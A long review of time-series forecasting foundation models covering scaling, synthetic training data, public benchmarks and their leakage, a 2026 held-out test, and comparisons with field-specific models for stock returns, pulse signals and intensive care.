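Larger versions of earlier forecasting models were sometimes worse than smaller ones, possibly because the best training settings change with size. The most important setting is the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the parameters. Its best value can differ tenfold between narrow and wide networks. Khwaja and colleagues used u-μP, which rescales the parameters and their updates so that the same learning rate works at every width. They could then find good settings on the 10-million-parameter network and use them for all five models.

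On GIFT-Eval, each model did better than the next smaller one. But on TIME, the 313-million-parameter model beat the 1-billion-parameter model on both average ranks and had the lowest MASE of all five. The gains also shrink with size. An eightfold increase, from 313 million to 2.5 billion parameters, improved the average rank on GIFT-Eval by 1.1 places. The much larger step from 22 million to 313 million is harder to interpret, because the three largest models trained on 5.04 trillion data points and the two smallest on 3.4 trillion. Khwaja and colleagues say the two smallest had stopped improving by that point.

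Khwaja and colleagues had the models forecast artificial series, each the sum of three waves, up to 8,192 steps ahead, which is twice the length of the series they had trained on. The smallest model's forecasts became flat or noisy. The 1-billion-parameter model kept the pattern, and the largest model was more accurate but still lost some of the structure. A properly fitted seasonal model would easily have continued the waves.

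### How unfamiliar were the domains?

Khwaja and colleagues write that their models had never seen any of the domains in the public benchmarks. That is true of most of them, but one of GIFT-Eval's seven domains, web and cloud operations, is close to Datadog's own data. Since they report averages over all tasks, readers can't tell how well the models did on, say, health care or sales alone. Server data may also share patterns with other domains. The number of requests to a company's computers probably rises and falls with its customers' working day, as electricity demand does.

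The search that excluded public data is also limited because it used a network about as small as the one in Zhang and colleagues' pairwise tests, and a larger network might have made better use of many domains. Khwaja and colleagues later fine-tuned the largest model on a mixture that was 45% public data. The fine-tuned model ranked above the original on GIFT-Eval, but its training data also included the benchmark's own training portion, so the gain doesn't show what public data in general contribute.

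The search also chose its mixtures by their scores on GIFT-Eval's validation data, so those series influenced the models' training data even though the models never trained on them. Si Salem and colleagues similarly compared eleven versions of their generator on samples of forecasts from the two benchmarks. A choice among eleven versions can carry at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, of information about a benchmark, and at least four of the versions scored within 1% of one another. Such tuning can determine which of several closely matched models ranks first, but it can't explain why a model trained without real data forecasts real series well.

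The knowledge that people put into the generators could explain much more. One of Moroshan and colleagues' generators imitates financial markets, with sudden shocks and volatile periods, and another imitates network traffic, with congestion and large-scale attacks. They chose a sawtooth wave partly because inventories run down slowly and are then refilled at once. Their simulated seasons have periods of 7, 30, 90, 182.6 and 365.25 steps, which for daily data are the week, month, quarter, half-year and year. TempoPFN never saw a shop's records, but its designers knew that shops have weekly cycles and included such cycles in the simulated data.

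Two of Nagpal and colleagues' generators allow a rough check on how much calendar periods matter. One, based on exponential smoothing, uses seasons of 4, 7, 12, 24 and 52 steps, as in quarterly, daily, monthly, hourly and weekly data. Another produces sawtooth, square and triangular waves with random frequencies. Moirai-Small beat seasonal naive after training on either type of data, with a CRPS of 0.820 for the calendar-based series and 0.870 for the random waves. Chronos-T5-Mini did much better after training on the random waves (1.328) than on the calendar-based series (1.976), but didn't beat seasonal naive in either case. Calendar periods were therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for beating seasonal naive, but the generators differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the periods.

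A direct test would be to train TempoPFN without the imitation markets. If its forecasts got worse only for financial series, the model would have been learning about one domain from that data, whereas a decline across many kinds of series would mean it had been learning something more general. Moroshan and colleagues do not list the market generator among those they removed in their tests.

Many of the patterns that the designers programmed into their generators, such as weekly cycles, aren't specific to one domain. Together they form the kind of general prior that others hope a network will learn from a broad corpus. The good results of TempoPFN and Toto 2.0 are evidence that such a prior exists and is useful, even if people supplied part of it.

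Khwaja and colleagues nevertheless doubt that a general format is the best one for their field. They call Datadog's measurements a distinct modality and say that treating them as ordinary time series loses a significant amount of information. For example, some are distributions rather than single numbers, and related series may be recorded at different intervals. The researchers plan to design future models around these features.

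## How well do general forecasting models do on benchmarks and on unseen data?

The main public benchmarks for general forecasting models are GIFT-Eval, TIME and fev-bench. Datadog's Toto 2.0 led the first two when it was released, but several other general models have since overtaken it. GIFT-Eval's 97 tasks draw on only 23 datasets, according to *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* by Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025). (This is not the Meyer of the t0 report.) For example, solar power output in Alabama appears at ten-minute, hourly, daily and weekly intervals, so a model that forecasts solar power well gets credit for that several times.

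The fev-bench benchmark puts more weight on outside information, with covariates in 42 of its 100 tasks. Its main figure is a skill score for the whole forecast distribution, based on the scaled quantile loss. This is the average loss over the quantiles divided by the error of a seasonal naive forecast on the series' own past. TIME, the newest of the three benchmarks, uses data that models are unlikely to have trained on. *It's TIME* (2026) explains that gains on the older benchmarks had slowed so much that real progress was hard to tell from noise and implementation details.

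TimesFM-3 ranked first on all three benchmarks when Google released it on 31 August 2026. On 15 October Mistral released Timestral, a family of four models, and the largest ranked first on all three. The table shows scores from Mistral's technical report, *Timestral*. Its fev-bench figure for TimesFM-3 is slightly higher than the 48.7% that The Forecasting Company listed in September. The MASE columns give error relative to seasonal naive.

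| Model | Developer | Parameters (millions) | GIFT-Eval MASE | TIME MASE | fev-bench skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestral-209M | Mistral | 209 | 0.658 | 0.626 | 50.4% |
| t0-gamma | The Forecasting Company | 256 | 0.661 | 0.637 | 49.4% |
| TimesFM-3 | Google | 331 | 0.667 | 0.640 | 49.0% |
| Timestral-28M | Mistral | 28 | 0.678 | 0.638 | 48.4% |
| t0-beta | The Forecasting Company | 256 | 0.687 | 0.665 | 46.7% |
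| Timer-S1 | Tsinghua University and ByteDance | 8,300 | 0.693 | 0.702 | – |
| Toto 2.0 (largest) | Datadog | 2,450 | 0.696 | 0.642 | 44.4% |
| TiRex-2 | NXAI | 83 | 0.697 | – | 45.5% |
| Chronos-2 | Amazon | about 120 | 0.698 | 0.662 | 47.3% |
| Timestral-5M | Mistral | 5 | 0.705 | 0.652 | 46.2% |

The lead on fev-bench changed again in November. *Time Flies When You Parallelise* (2026) presents ci-proto, five models from Continuous Intelligence. The largest has 167 million parameters and ranks first for both point forecasts and full distributions. The smallest has only 3.5 million parameters but a lower average scaled quantile loss than TimesFM-3. The developers report standard benchmark scores only for fev-bench, so Timestral still leads on the other two benchmarks.

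Part of a leaderboard score comes from processing around the model. The ci-proto developers forecast each series twice, once upside down, and average the results. They raise negative forecasts to zero if the series has never been negative, and round forecasts if it contains only whole numbers. For strongly trending series, they forecast the step-to-step changes instead of the values, using two constants fitted on fev-bench's validation data. TimesFM-3 and Timestral also use the upside-down forecast and the rule about negative values. These steps are legitimate, but a user who runs the model without them may get somewhat worse forecasts than those scored on the leaderboard.

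The top models also have similar scores. On GIFT-Eval, Timestral-209M has only 1.4% less error than TimesFM-3. On fev-bench, TimesFM-3 and Chronos-2 both have higher overall scores than t0-beta, but t0-beta beat TimesFM-3 on 25 of the 100 tasks and Chronos-2 on 43. A user with one kind of data could easily be better off with a lower-ranked model.

### Size and accuracy

Timer-S1 is by far the largest model in the table. It is a mixture of experts with 8.3 billion parameters, of which 0.75 billion are active for any one token. In March 2026, Liu, Su and colleagues reported in *Timer-S1* that it had the best GIFT-Eval scores of any pretrained model. Seven months later, Timestral-28M had lower error with about a three-hundredth of the parameters. On TIME, even the 5-million-parameter Timestral did better than Timer-S1.

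Larger models do forecast more accurately when developers keep everything else the same. The largest Timestral model has forty times as many parameters as the smallest, and its error on GIFT-Eval is 6.7% lower. Most of that improvement comes at the smaller sizes, and going from 123 million to 209 million parameters reduces the error by only 0.2%.

Differences in training probably matter more. Liu and colleagues trained Timer-S1 on more than a trillion time points from energy, finance, health, climate and other fields, with some synthetic data. Mistral trained Timestral only on synthetic series in the first, longer phase, and added real series in the second. Timestral's success therefore gives little support to the idea that more real data from more domains is what makes a forecaster good. This isn't a controlled comparison, though, because the two models also differ in architecture and in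 the rest of their training.

### What the averages leave out

General models clearly beat simple methods on average, but not on every task. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reproduces a snapshot of GIFT-Eval in which all three zero-shot models had lower aggregate error than every statistical method and conventional neural network listed. Ross reviewed the fev-bench results in March 2026 and found that simple methods matched or beat foundation models on 17 of the 100 tasks. These methods included exponential smoothing, linear regression on past values, and decision trees that use past values as inputs.

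Ross is concerned by the count of 17, and points out that nobody still uses simple word-counting models for real language tasks. But if a different simple method wins each time, a forecaster would have to know in advance which one to choose. The count also predates TimesFM-3 and Timestral. By September, t0-beta had lower loss than seasonal naive on all 100 tasks, but this is a weaker test because seasonal naive is only one of the simple methods.

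Seasonal naive is also a weak baseline for some kinds of series. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) splits the short-horizon part of GIFT-Eval into eight categories, and TimesFM-3 had 30% to 49% less error than seasonal naive in each. In the first category, extending the average past trend as a straight line had 19.5% less error than seasonal naive. TimesFM-3 had 40% less error than seasonal naive in that category, but only 26% less than the straight line.

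Averages can also favour the wrong model for a particular field. Suppose a benchmark has 90 energy tasks and 10 health tasks. Relative to seasonal naive, model A has an error of 0.60 on energy and 1.10 on health, and model B has 0.65 and 0.70. With the usual geometric mean, A scores 0.637 and B scores 0.655, so A ranks first even though a hospital would do better with seasonal naive than with A. *Time-Series Foundation Models Require Explicit Domain-Level Benchmarks*, a position paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues for reporting results by domain. In its tests of seven models on 72 datasets from health care, finance, energy, nature, transport and retail, performance varied substantially between domains.

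The choice of datasets has a similar effect. Meyer and colleagues cite an experiment by Roque and colleagues in which picking just four test datasets could make any one of 46% of the models look like the best. General models can still be useful, but a retailer should test candidates on retail data before choosing one.

General forecasting models can fail on simple patterns, not just on data from unusual domains. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (Stein, 2026) tests models on patterns that should be trivial to continue, such as steady trends, regular cycles, and a covariate that moves shortly before the target does. Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto often forecast them poorly. Fine-tuning improved Chronos-2 on some patterns and made it worse on others. Stein found the same weakness with leading covariates in real sensor data. If general models are good because they have learned patterns common to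 all domains, they should do well on these series.

General models do worse still at detecting anomalies. The usual method is to let the model forecast or reconstruct a series and raise an alarm when its error is large. Zhu, Carpentier and Verbeke (2026), in *When Foundation Models Are One-Liners*, tested five model families, including Chronos and TimesFM, against two rules that each fit on one line of code. One computes the variance in a moving window. The other is the squared difference between neighbouring values:

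$$s_t=(x_t-x_{t-1})^2$$

If a temperature sensor reads 20, 21, 20 and then 35, the scores are 1, 1 and 225, so the jump stands out. None of the five families did significantly better than these rules, whatever the model size or length of history. Zhu and colleagues conclude that anomalies are not consistently harder to forecast than normal data. For example, a sensor stuck at 20 degrees is easy to forecast.

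This fits Dai and colleagues' argument that a flat line can mean a fault in one domain and a shop being closed in another. Major and colleagues found that pretraining improved anomaly detection, but they compared pretrained networks only with random ones, which doesn't show that the pretrained networks would beat a one-line rule.

### Test data that the models have already seen

Leakage, which occurs when a model's training corpus contains the test data or something closely tied to it, could inflate all these benchmark scores. Meyer and colleagues traced 401 datasets through the papers on 22 models published up to January 2026. Only 6%, or about 24, had never been in any model's training data. Lag-Llama and Timer, for example, were pretrained on a set of Australian electricity demand series that was used as an unseen test for Chronos and TimesFM.

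The 6% covers only data that none of the 22 models trained on. To compare just two models, a researcher can use any dataset that neither trained on, which leaves many more. Recognising the data is harder, because archives rename, rescale and resample it. One electricity dataset has at least three names. The ci-proto developers therefore compared the data values and found overlaps between a training collection and fev-bench even where the names differed.

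Removing every copy of the test series from the training data still leaves indirect leakage, which occurs when a model trains on other series that record the same events. Meyer and colleagues demonstrated this with the stock market crash of early 2020. They trained two versions of a small transformer on 484 series, including seven stock indices but not the S&P 500, which they kept for testing. The seven indices ended in December 2019 for the first version and continued through the crash to December 2020 for the second. Up to 1 May 2020, the second version's average error on the S&P 500 was about 190 points, compared with 217 for the first, and it was more accurate in eight of ten runs. After that date, the two were equally accurate.

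An earlier experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz, which Meyer and colleagues also describe, shows a larger effect. The task was to forecast passenger numbers on the Madrid metro without any metro data in training. The error was 43% lower when the training data for buses, roads and trains extended into the test period. Nearly all the training series were closely related to the metro, but such series are a small minority in a large corpus.

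Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, measured direct leakage in the original Chronos, a released model. They used daily rain-gauge records from the United States, some of which are in its training data. They matched 299 test windows value by value with the training files and compared them with 300 windows from other gauges in the same network and years. If Chronos had memorised its training data, it should have forecast the gauges in that data better.

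Chronos forecast the gauges in its training data slightly worse than the others. Those gauges were probably harder to predict, because five models from other families also did worse on them, and those models' published training data don't include any of the gauges tested. After adjusting for difficulty, Yang and colleagues estimate that training on a gauge's own record improved Chronos's log loss by at most 5% to 6%. With an improvement of that size, the model would assign about 10% more probability to the actual values.

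They also planted copies of rain records in a training set to test how many repetitions a model needs to memorise a record. A version of Chronos with 46 million parameters had to train on an exact copy about 20 times before its forecasts of that record improved noticeably more than its forecasts of unseen records. They estimate that the chance of its original pretraining including a particular test window in full was only about one in 550. TimesFM was more susceptible, learning from near copies after 40 repetitions and from blends of the records with other series after 20, so indirect leakage may matter more for it.

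These results cover only rainfall. If they hold for other data, leakage is far too small to explain why the leading models have a third less error than seasonal naive. It could still change which of them ranks first, because the gaps between them are only 1% or 2%.

### A test on data from 2026

In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested 13 forecasters only on data from 2026 to try to avoid leakage. Four were classical methods: seasonal naive, Theta, and automatic versions of ARIMA and exponential smoothing. Three, including the well-known forecasting network N-BEATS, were machine-learning methods trained separately on each group of series. The other six were pretrained: two versions of Chronos-Bolt, Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5, TimesFM-3 and Moirai 2.

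Every forecast started on 1 January 2026. The series came from five domains. They form seven groups because Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested Wikipedia page views at three intervals. The table shows average MASE as Hyndman and Koehler defined it, so a value above 1 doesn't mean that a method did worse than seasonal naive in the test period.

| Group | Series | Forecast length | Best classical method | Best method trained on the group | Chronos-2 | TimesFM-3 |
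|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, daily | 500 | 14 days | 0.928 (ARIMA) | 0.870 | 0.734 | 0.689 |
| Wikipedia, weekly | 500 | 13 weeks | 1.499 (Theta) | 1.202 | 1.106 | 1.073 |
| Wikipedia, monthly | 500 | 8 months | 0.746 (Theta) | 0.786 | 0.620 | 0.623 |
| Weather, hourly | 300 | 48 hours | 1.191 (ARIMA) | 1.093 | 1.043 | 1.069 |
| Air quality, hourly | 379 | 48 hours | 1.024 (ARIMA) | 0.903 | 0.895 | 0.901 |
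| Electricity, hourly | 46 | 48 hours | 1.045 (Theta) | 1.227 | 1.155 | 1.157 |
| Exchange rates, daily | 29 | 14 days | 2.405 (seasonal naive) | 2.539 | 2.390 | 2.418 |

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked the forecasters on each series and tested whether the differences in average rank could be due to chance. Pretrained models ranked first in five of the seven groups. Theta ranked first on electricity, but its lead over the top pretrained models was not statistically significant. On exchange rates, the test found no significant difference among the 13 methods. Most economists would expect this, since hardly any method reliably beats a naive forecast of exchange rates.

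The pretrained models' advantage here is larger over classical methods than over networks trained only on the series being forecast. On air quality, the best pretrained model had 12.6% less error than the best classical method, but less than 1% less than N-BEATS, a network trained only on those series. On weather, the same change of comparison reduces the lead from 12.5% to under 5%. The lead is largest on weekly page views, at 28% over Theta, but Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi put the classical methods at a disadvantage there by running them without a yearly cycle, because an ARIMA search with a 52-week season ran out of memory. The best network trained on the weekly series had 12% more error than TimesFM-3.

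The electricity result is based on only 46 series from Denmark over 48 hours, and the first 24 hours were New Year's Day. The models received twelve weeks of history, which included no earlier New Year's Day. A test with many starting dates might have turned out differently, in either direction.

TimesFM-3 could also have been trained on some of the test data. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi write that every model came out before 1 January 2026, but Google released TimesFM-3 eight months after that date and lists Wikimedia page views among its training sources. Their conclusions don't depend on TimesFM-3, because TimesFM 2.5, which Google released in September 2025, had almost the same error on the daily page views (0.695).

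In the same study, the pretrained models underestimated uncertainty. An 80% interval should contain the actual value 80% of the time. Averaged over the seven groups, TimesFM-3's intervals contained it 74% of the time and Moirai 2's 71%. Theta's intervals were too wide and contained it 89% of the time. A shop that set its stock levels from these intervals would run out more often than planned with TimesFM-3 and keep too much stock with Theta. The pretrained models still had lower quantile loss than Theta in most groups, because quantile loss also penalizes intervals that are too wide.

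They were also fast. Chronos-2 took a median of 0.02 seconds per series, and automatic ARIMA took 3.8 seconds. At those rates, forecasting 100,000 series on the same machine would take about half an hour with Chronos-2 and more than four days with automatic ARIMA. This suggests that general models are useful even in fields where they are no more accurate than a classical method.

### Does familiarity with a domain explain the gains?

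Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi first expected pretrained models to have the largest advantage on series with a certain amount of seasonality or randomness, but neither property predicted where the advantage was largest. Page views and exchange rates were equally irregular by their measure, yet the pretrained models did very well on one and had no advantage on the other.

TimesFM's developers describe a training corpus made up mostly of Wikipedia page views, with roughly 100 billion time points up to late 2023. The test data came from later dates but were of the same kind and at the same intervals. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi argue that testing on later dates rules out the possibility that a model memorised the values, but not that it was trained on similar data from the same domain. They therefore argue that benchmarks should hold out whole domains.

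To support this, they ranked the six pretrained models against each other on every series. The TimesFM models ranked on average 0.53 places better than the Chronos models on the 1,500 Wikipedia series, but only 0.09 places better on the other 754. Since all the models forecast the same series, this difference can't come from some series being hard for every model.

The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. For a randomly chosen Wikipedia series and a randomly chosen other series, TimesFM's advantage over Chronos is larger on the Wikipedia series only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The pattern also doesn't hold at every interval. TimesFM-3 did better than Chronos-2 on daily and weekly page views, but Chronos-2 had slightly lower error on monthly ones, even though TimesFM's corpus also included monthly page views.

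Sampling frequency could explain the difference instead. None of the Wikipedia series in the study are hourly, whereas 725 of the 754 other series are. TimesFM may be better than Chronos on daily and weekly data, whatever the subject. The remaining 29 series are daily exchange rates, which are too few and too unpredictable to show whether this is true.

The weather results offer some support for the idea that models do better on domains they saw in training. Chronos-2 ranked first on Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's weather data, which came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. Yang and colleagues mention that the original Chronos trained on ERA5, and Ross notes that Chronos-2's real training data are mostly about climate, transport and energy. Each model family therefore did best on a domain that featured heavily in its training.

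Even so, familiarity with Wikipedia probably explains only part of the large gains there. On daily page views, Chronos-2 had 21% less error than the best classical method, and TimesFM-3 had 26% less. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi do not report whether Chronos or Moirai had trained on page views. If Chronos-2 had not, then a model without any experience of Wikipedia achieved about four-fifths of TimesFM-3's gain, and familiarity can account for at most the remaining fifth. If it had, familiarity might explain more of the gain, but the comparison can't show how a model without that knowledge would do, because both models had it.

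The gains might also come from a more general feature of page views, which jump when a celebrity dies or a film comes out and then fade. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi think a model learns the shape of such bursts from years of page views. But bursts fade in many other domains too, so a model could also have learned this from other data. A developer could test this by training TimesFM with and without page views and comparing the two versions on Wikipedia series from after the training period.

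### Cloud computing and live benchmarks

Cloud computing is the clearest failure in a domain new to the models. In *Performance of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models on Cloud Data* (2025), Toner and colleagues tested several zero-shot models on demand data from four Huawei data centres. None of the models had trained on these data or any other cloud demand data. Seasonal naive beat all of them on every dataset and at every forecast length, often by a wide margin. Its MASE was typically half that of TimesFM.

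Lack of familiarity can't be the whole reason the models failed on cloud demand, because TempoPFN never trained on a real series from any domain and still beats seasonal naive comfortably on average. Cloud demand may have patterns that the training corpora and synthetic data generators of the time did not cover well, such as sudden spikes on top of a very regular daily cycle. Toner and colleagues also tested the models available in early 2025, before Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 and Toto 2.0, the last of which Datadog trained on its own server data. Their result is good evidence that a general model can fail badly in a new domain, but not that current models still fail on cloud demand.

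Researchers have begun to build benchmarks that can't leak in the usual way because the test data don't exist yet when the models make their forecasts. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) presents one that keeps adding new data instead of using a fixed set of public series. Another, Impermanent, by Garza and colleagues, uses counts of activity on the software platform GitHub, such as new stars and reported issues. Its forecasts must be submitted before the outcomes are known, according to *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026), which applies a similar rule to the carbon intensity of electricity in nine Nordic price zones. In that study, a scheduled program issues each 96-hour forecast a few hours after midnight, when most of those hours are still to come.

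Live tests are a fair way to compare models, but the difference between a model's live scores and its earlier scores doesn't measure leakage. Yang and colleagues found that rainfall from June 2024 onwards was easier for Chronos to forecast than rainfall at the same group of gauges in 2010 to 2014. Someone who compared scores from the two periods would have mistaken a change in the weather for a change in the model's skill. A model can also do well on a live test because it was trained on earlier data from the same domain. For example, a developer could prepare a model for Impermanent by training it on ten years of earlier GitHub activity without breaking any rule about dates.

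## Do models built for one field beat general ones?

A model built for one field, such as one trained on ten years of GitHub activity, might beat TimesFM-3 on GitHub data because it has seen more of that data, because it takes inputs that TimesFM-3 can't, or because its design suits the field. Developers of field-specific models often change the training data, inputs and design all at once, so a win doesn't show that a field is a better basis for a foundation model than a data type. When researchers have kept some of these constant, the field-specific model's lead has often shrunk.

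### Stock returns

Daily stock returns are a hard test because they are almost unpredictable. Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin (2026), in *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*, note that forecasts in this field typically explain less than 1% of the variance of returns (an R² below 0.01). If returns and their history follow a joint normal distribution, the information *I* that the past contains about a future return satisfies

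$$1-R^2=e^{-2I}$$

An R² of 1% therefore corresponds to only 0.005 nats per forecast, and it reduces the root mean squared error by just 0.5%.

One study compared general models, including TimesFM 2.5 and Chronos-2, with five kinds of network trained from scratch on the stock being forecast. General models won eight of the ten tasks, which covered five American stocks and two ways of measuring returns. But the general models hardly improved on forecasting a return of zero every day. The improvement was statistically significant only for Chronos on Amazon and Moirai 2 on Google.

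A single stock provides little training data, so these networks were a weak comparison. Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, instead trained field-specific models on the pooled returns of thousands of stocks. In their main test, models forecast the next day's return of American stocks from 2001 to 2023. Each day, they ranked the stocks by forecast return, bought the top tenth and bet against the bottom tenth. The table shows results for forecasts based on 512 days of history. The Sharpe ratio is the portfolio's average annual return, before trading costs, divided by the standard deviation of that return.

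| Model | Parameters (millions) | Training | R² | Direction correct | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | – | US stocks | −0.03% | 51.2% | 6.39 |
| Chronos | 710 | General | −1.37% | 51.0% | 2.92 |
| Chronos | 710 | General, then US stocks | −1.89% | 50.3% | −0.32 |
| Chronos | 46 | US stocks | −0.59% | 51.4% | 5.42 |
| TimesFM 2 | 500 | General | −2.80% | 49.8% | −0.18 |
| TimesFM 2 | 500 | General, then US stocks | −146.79% | 50.0% | −0.73 |
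| TimesFM | 20 | US stocks | −14.75% | 51.1% | 3.61 |

Every model had a negative R², meaning its squared error was larger than if it had always forecast zero. The versions of Chronos and TimesFM trained only on stocks still ranked stocks much better than far larger general versions did. Every model received only a stock's past returns, so extra inputs can't explain the difference. CatBoost, a general-purpose method that combines many small decision trees, ranked stocks better still. Its success is evidence for training on the field's data rather than for designing a model specially for it.

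The fine-tuned models also trained on stock returns, yet they ranked stocks worst of all. Rahimikia and colleagues conclude that a model should learn from financial data from the start. But they fine-tuned each model with its developers' recommended settings, without adjusting them. Fine-tuning raised TimesFM 2's squared error from 3% to 147% above that of always predicting zero, which suggests that the settings were unsuitable. Better fine-tuning might have preserved more of what the models had already learned.

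Other results in the same study favor training on broader data. Adding returns from other countries and monthly company characteristics to the training data raised the small TimesFM's Sharpe ratio to 7.62, above CatBoost's. Adding artificial series instead of the company characteristics gave comparable gains, although these series came from a generator like KernelSynth and had nothing to do with finance.

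Datadog's Toto, a general model, also came close to CatBoost without fine-tuning, with a Sharpe ratio of 6.10. It ranked the stocks well, but its R² was −111% because its forecasts were far too large. Dividing them all by a large constant would remove most of the excess error and leave the ranking unchanged. Most other general models did much worse, so an investor would have had to know in advance which one to pick.

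None of these portfolios would have been easy to trade. CatBoost's Sharpe ratio was 12.69 among the smallest quarter of companies and 0.16 among the largest. With trading costs of 0.4%, every model for which Rahimikia and colleagues report results after costs lost money.

### Other financial forecasts

Ding and colleagues also tested Delphyne on financial tasks where more is predictable. The earlier experiments with this model concerned the harm from mixing data, but the team also trained a version only on financial data. This allows a fairly clean comparison, because all versions have the same design and receive the same inputs. The table shows errors before and after fine-tuning, and lower is better.

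| Task | Finance only | General only | Both | Moirai | Simple method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of next-day stock returns (log loss) | 1.750 → 1.746 | 1.775 → 1.757 | 1.762 → 1.741 | 1.776 → 1.788 | about 1.75 (GARCH) |
| Trading volume every five minutes (squared error) | 0.965 → 0.530 | 0.930 → 0.557 | 0.728 → 0.551 | 0.767 → 0.620 | 0.602 (average of past values) |
| Company sales growth (absolute error) | 0.128 → 0.079 | 0.101 → 0.073 | 0.099 → 0.071 | 0.091 → 0.093 | 0.100 (data provider's model) |

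Financial training helped most with forecasting the distribution of returns. Before fine-tuning, the finance-only version assigned about 2.5% more probability to actual returns than the general version did. But it only matched GARCH, a model with a handful of parameters. The best fine-tuned version assigned about 1% more probability to actual returns than GARCH did. In forecasting the variance of returns, all three versions were within 0.6% of one another before fine-tuning and had about 9% less error than GARCH. Fine-tuning made all three slightly worse at forecasting variance.

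General data worked better for predicting sales growth. Ding and colleagues estimated the current quarter's growth for 211 American companies from card transactions and earlier growth. The finance-only version did worst of the three, both before and after fine-tuning. Companies' sales depend on shoppers, and sales records may have more in common with other business series than with share prices. "Finance" includes both, so it is questionable as a single domain.

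In forecasts of trading volume, no pretrained model beat an average of past values without fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the finance-only version did best, but PatchTST, a network trained only on this task, was almost as good (0.534). The test covered just four funds over about a week.

### Pulse signals

Smartwatches and hospital finger clips measure the pulse by shining light through the skin, a method called photoplethysmography, or PPG. In *Benchmarking Generalist and Specialist Time-Series Foundation Models for PPG-Based Health Assessment*, Kataria, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared four general models with four pretrained on pulse signals, on 23 tasks ranging from detecting an irregular heartbeat to estimating blood sugar. For each task, they also included the best of eight conventional methods, such as decision trees and small networks.

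After fine-tuning, the pulse models won 10 tasks, the general models 7.5 and the conventional methods 5.5, with ties split, but the margins varied widely. The best pulse model had an average error of 5.9 beats per minute when estimating heart rate during everyday activities, compared with 9.0 for the best general model. Detection of atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heartbeat, was measured by F1 score, which combines the share of cases that a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A pulse model led on one dataset (93.9% against 87.8%), and Chronos-2 led on another (69.7% against 67.9%).

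Kataria and colleagues trained a network with the design and training recipe of MOMENT, a general model, but used only pulse recordings, to separate the effect of the data from that of the design. On six classification tasks, the original MOMENT scored 74.0% on average after fine-tuning and the pulse version 68.8%. On 45 tasks that required estimating a number, the pulse version won 15.5, Chronos-2 won 14.25 and the original MOMENT won 8. Training only on pulse data therefore helped with estimation but hurt classification.

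The pulse models' advantage was clearest when the researchers froze the pretrained networks and trained only a final layer. In that setting, a pulse model was best on 8 of 11 targets that directly affect the pulse wave, such as heart rate and blood oxygen, but on only about a quarter of blood chemistry targets. Fine-tuning the whole network narrowed the gap, so the value of a field-specific model depends partly on how much further training the user can do.

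Training on pulse data also gave no consistent advantage when Kataria and colleagues tested tuned models on new datasets. The pulse model GPT-PPG transferred best on classification and worst on numerical estimates, while the pulse version of MOMENT did the reverse. A hospital choosing a model for a new device would have to test it on data from that device.

### Intensive care

*A Cardiorespiratory Foundation Model Pretrained on Ten Physiological Signals* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer advantage for a medical model. The researchers trained CARMEN on hospital recordings from Seoul, covering ten signals such as heart traces, blood pressure and breathing. They then froze both CARMEN and MOMENT, a general time-series model, and trained a final layer on each for each of 19 tasks. CARMEN was significantly better on 16 tasks, and there was no significant difference on the other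 three.

One task was to predict, from five minutes of monitoring during surgery, whether a patient's blood pressure would become dangerously low five minutes later. CARMEN had an AUROC of 0.895 and MOMENT 0.664. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random case than to a random non-case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. But a network with CARMEN's design and no pretraining reached 0.888, so pretraining on medical data accounts for almost none of the gap.

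Much of the difference comes from how the models treat the level of a signal. The usual rescaling makes an average blood pressure of 55 mmHg look the same as one of 85 if the waves have the same shape. A forecasting model can restore the level at the end, but a model that predicts whether a patient is in danger needs the level while making that prediction, because doctors often intervene when average pressure falls below 65. CARMEN therefore passes the original mean and standard deviation to every layer.

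Lee and colleagues also trained a version without levels. Its AUROC for predicting low blood pressure was 0.782, compared with 0.894 for the otherwise identical full model. That difference is about half as large as CARMEN's lead over MOMENT. Among patients whose pressure was already below 65, low blood pressure followed in 29.9% of cases. The full model predicted an average risk of 26.9% for these patients, while the version without levels predicted 7.2%. A general model could use levels too, since the method isn't specific to medicine.

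CARMEN also transferred well between countries. It outperformed the other models on most of the ten tasks that used American data, although Lee and colleagues trained only the final layers on that data. Training on body signals was not enough to produce such results. CARMEN significantly beat two other foundation models for body signals, one on 14 of the 19 tasks and the other on 17, about as often as it beat MOMENT.

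Models trained on hospital records, such as laboratory results and hourly vital signs, transfer less easily. Jagd, DeVries and Winther (2025), in *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series*, confirmed earlier findings that a model trained on one collection of intensive-care records does poorly on another. They then pretrained a network on two collections and fine-tuned it on a third to predict deaths. The table compares its average precision (in percent) with that of the same network without pretraining.

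| Collection held out | Patients for fine-tuning | With pretraining | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 1,000 | 36.2 | 27.6 |
| MIMIC-III | 9,000 | 43.6 | 37.1 |
| MIMIC-IV | 1,000 | 29.0 | 26.1 |
| MIMIC-IV | 9,000 | 38.8 | 38.4 |
| eICU | 1,000 | 28.4 | 20.9 |
| eICU | 9,000 | 35.2 | 31.6 |

MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV come from the same hospital in Boston and overlap in time, so they are not really separate tests. The eICU collection comes from many other American hospitals, so results on it are the best evidence that a model transfers to new hospitals. *PULSE-ICU* (2025), which describes an intensive-care model for 18 prediction tasks, also suggests that pretraining reduces the need to build a new model for each hospital.

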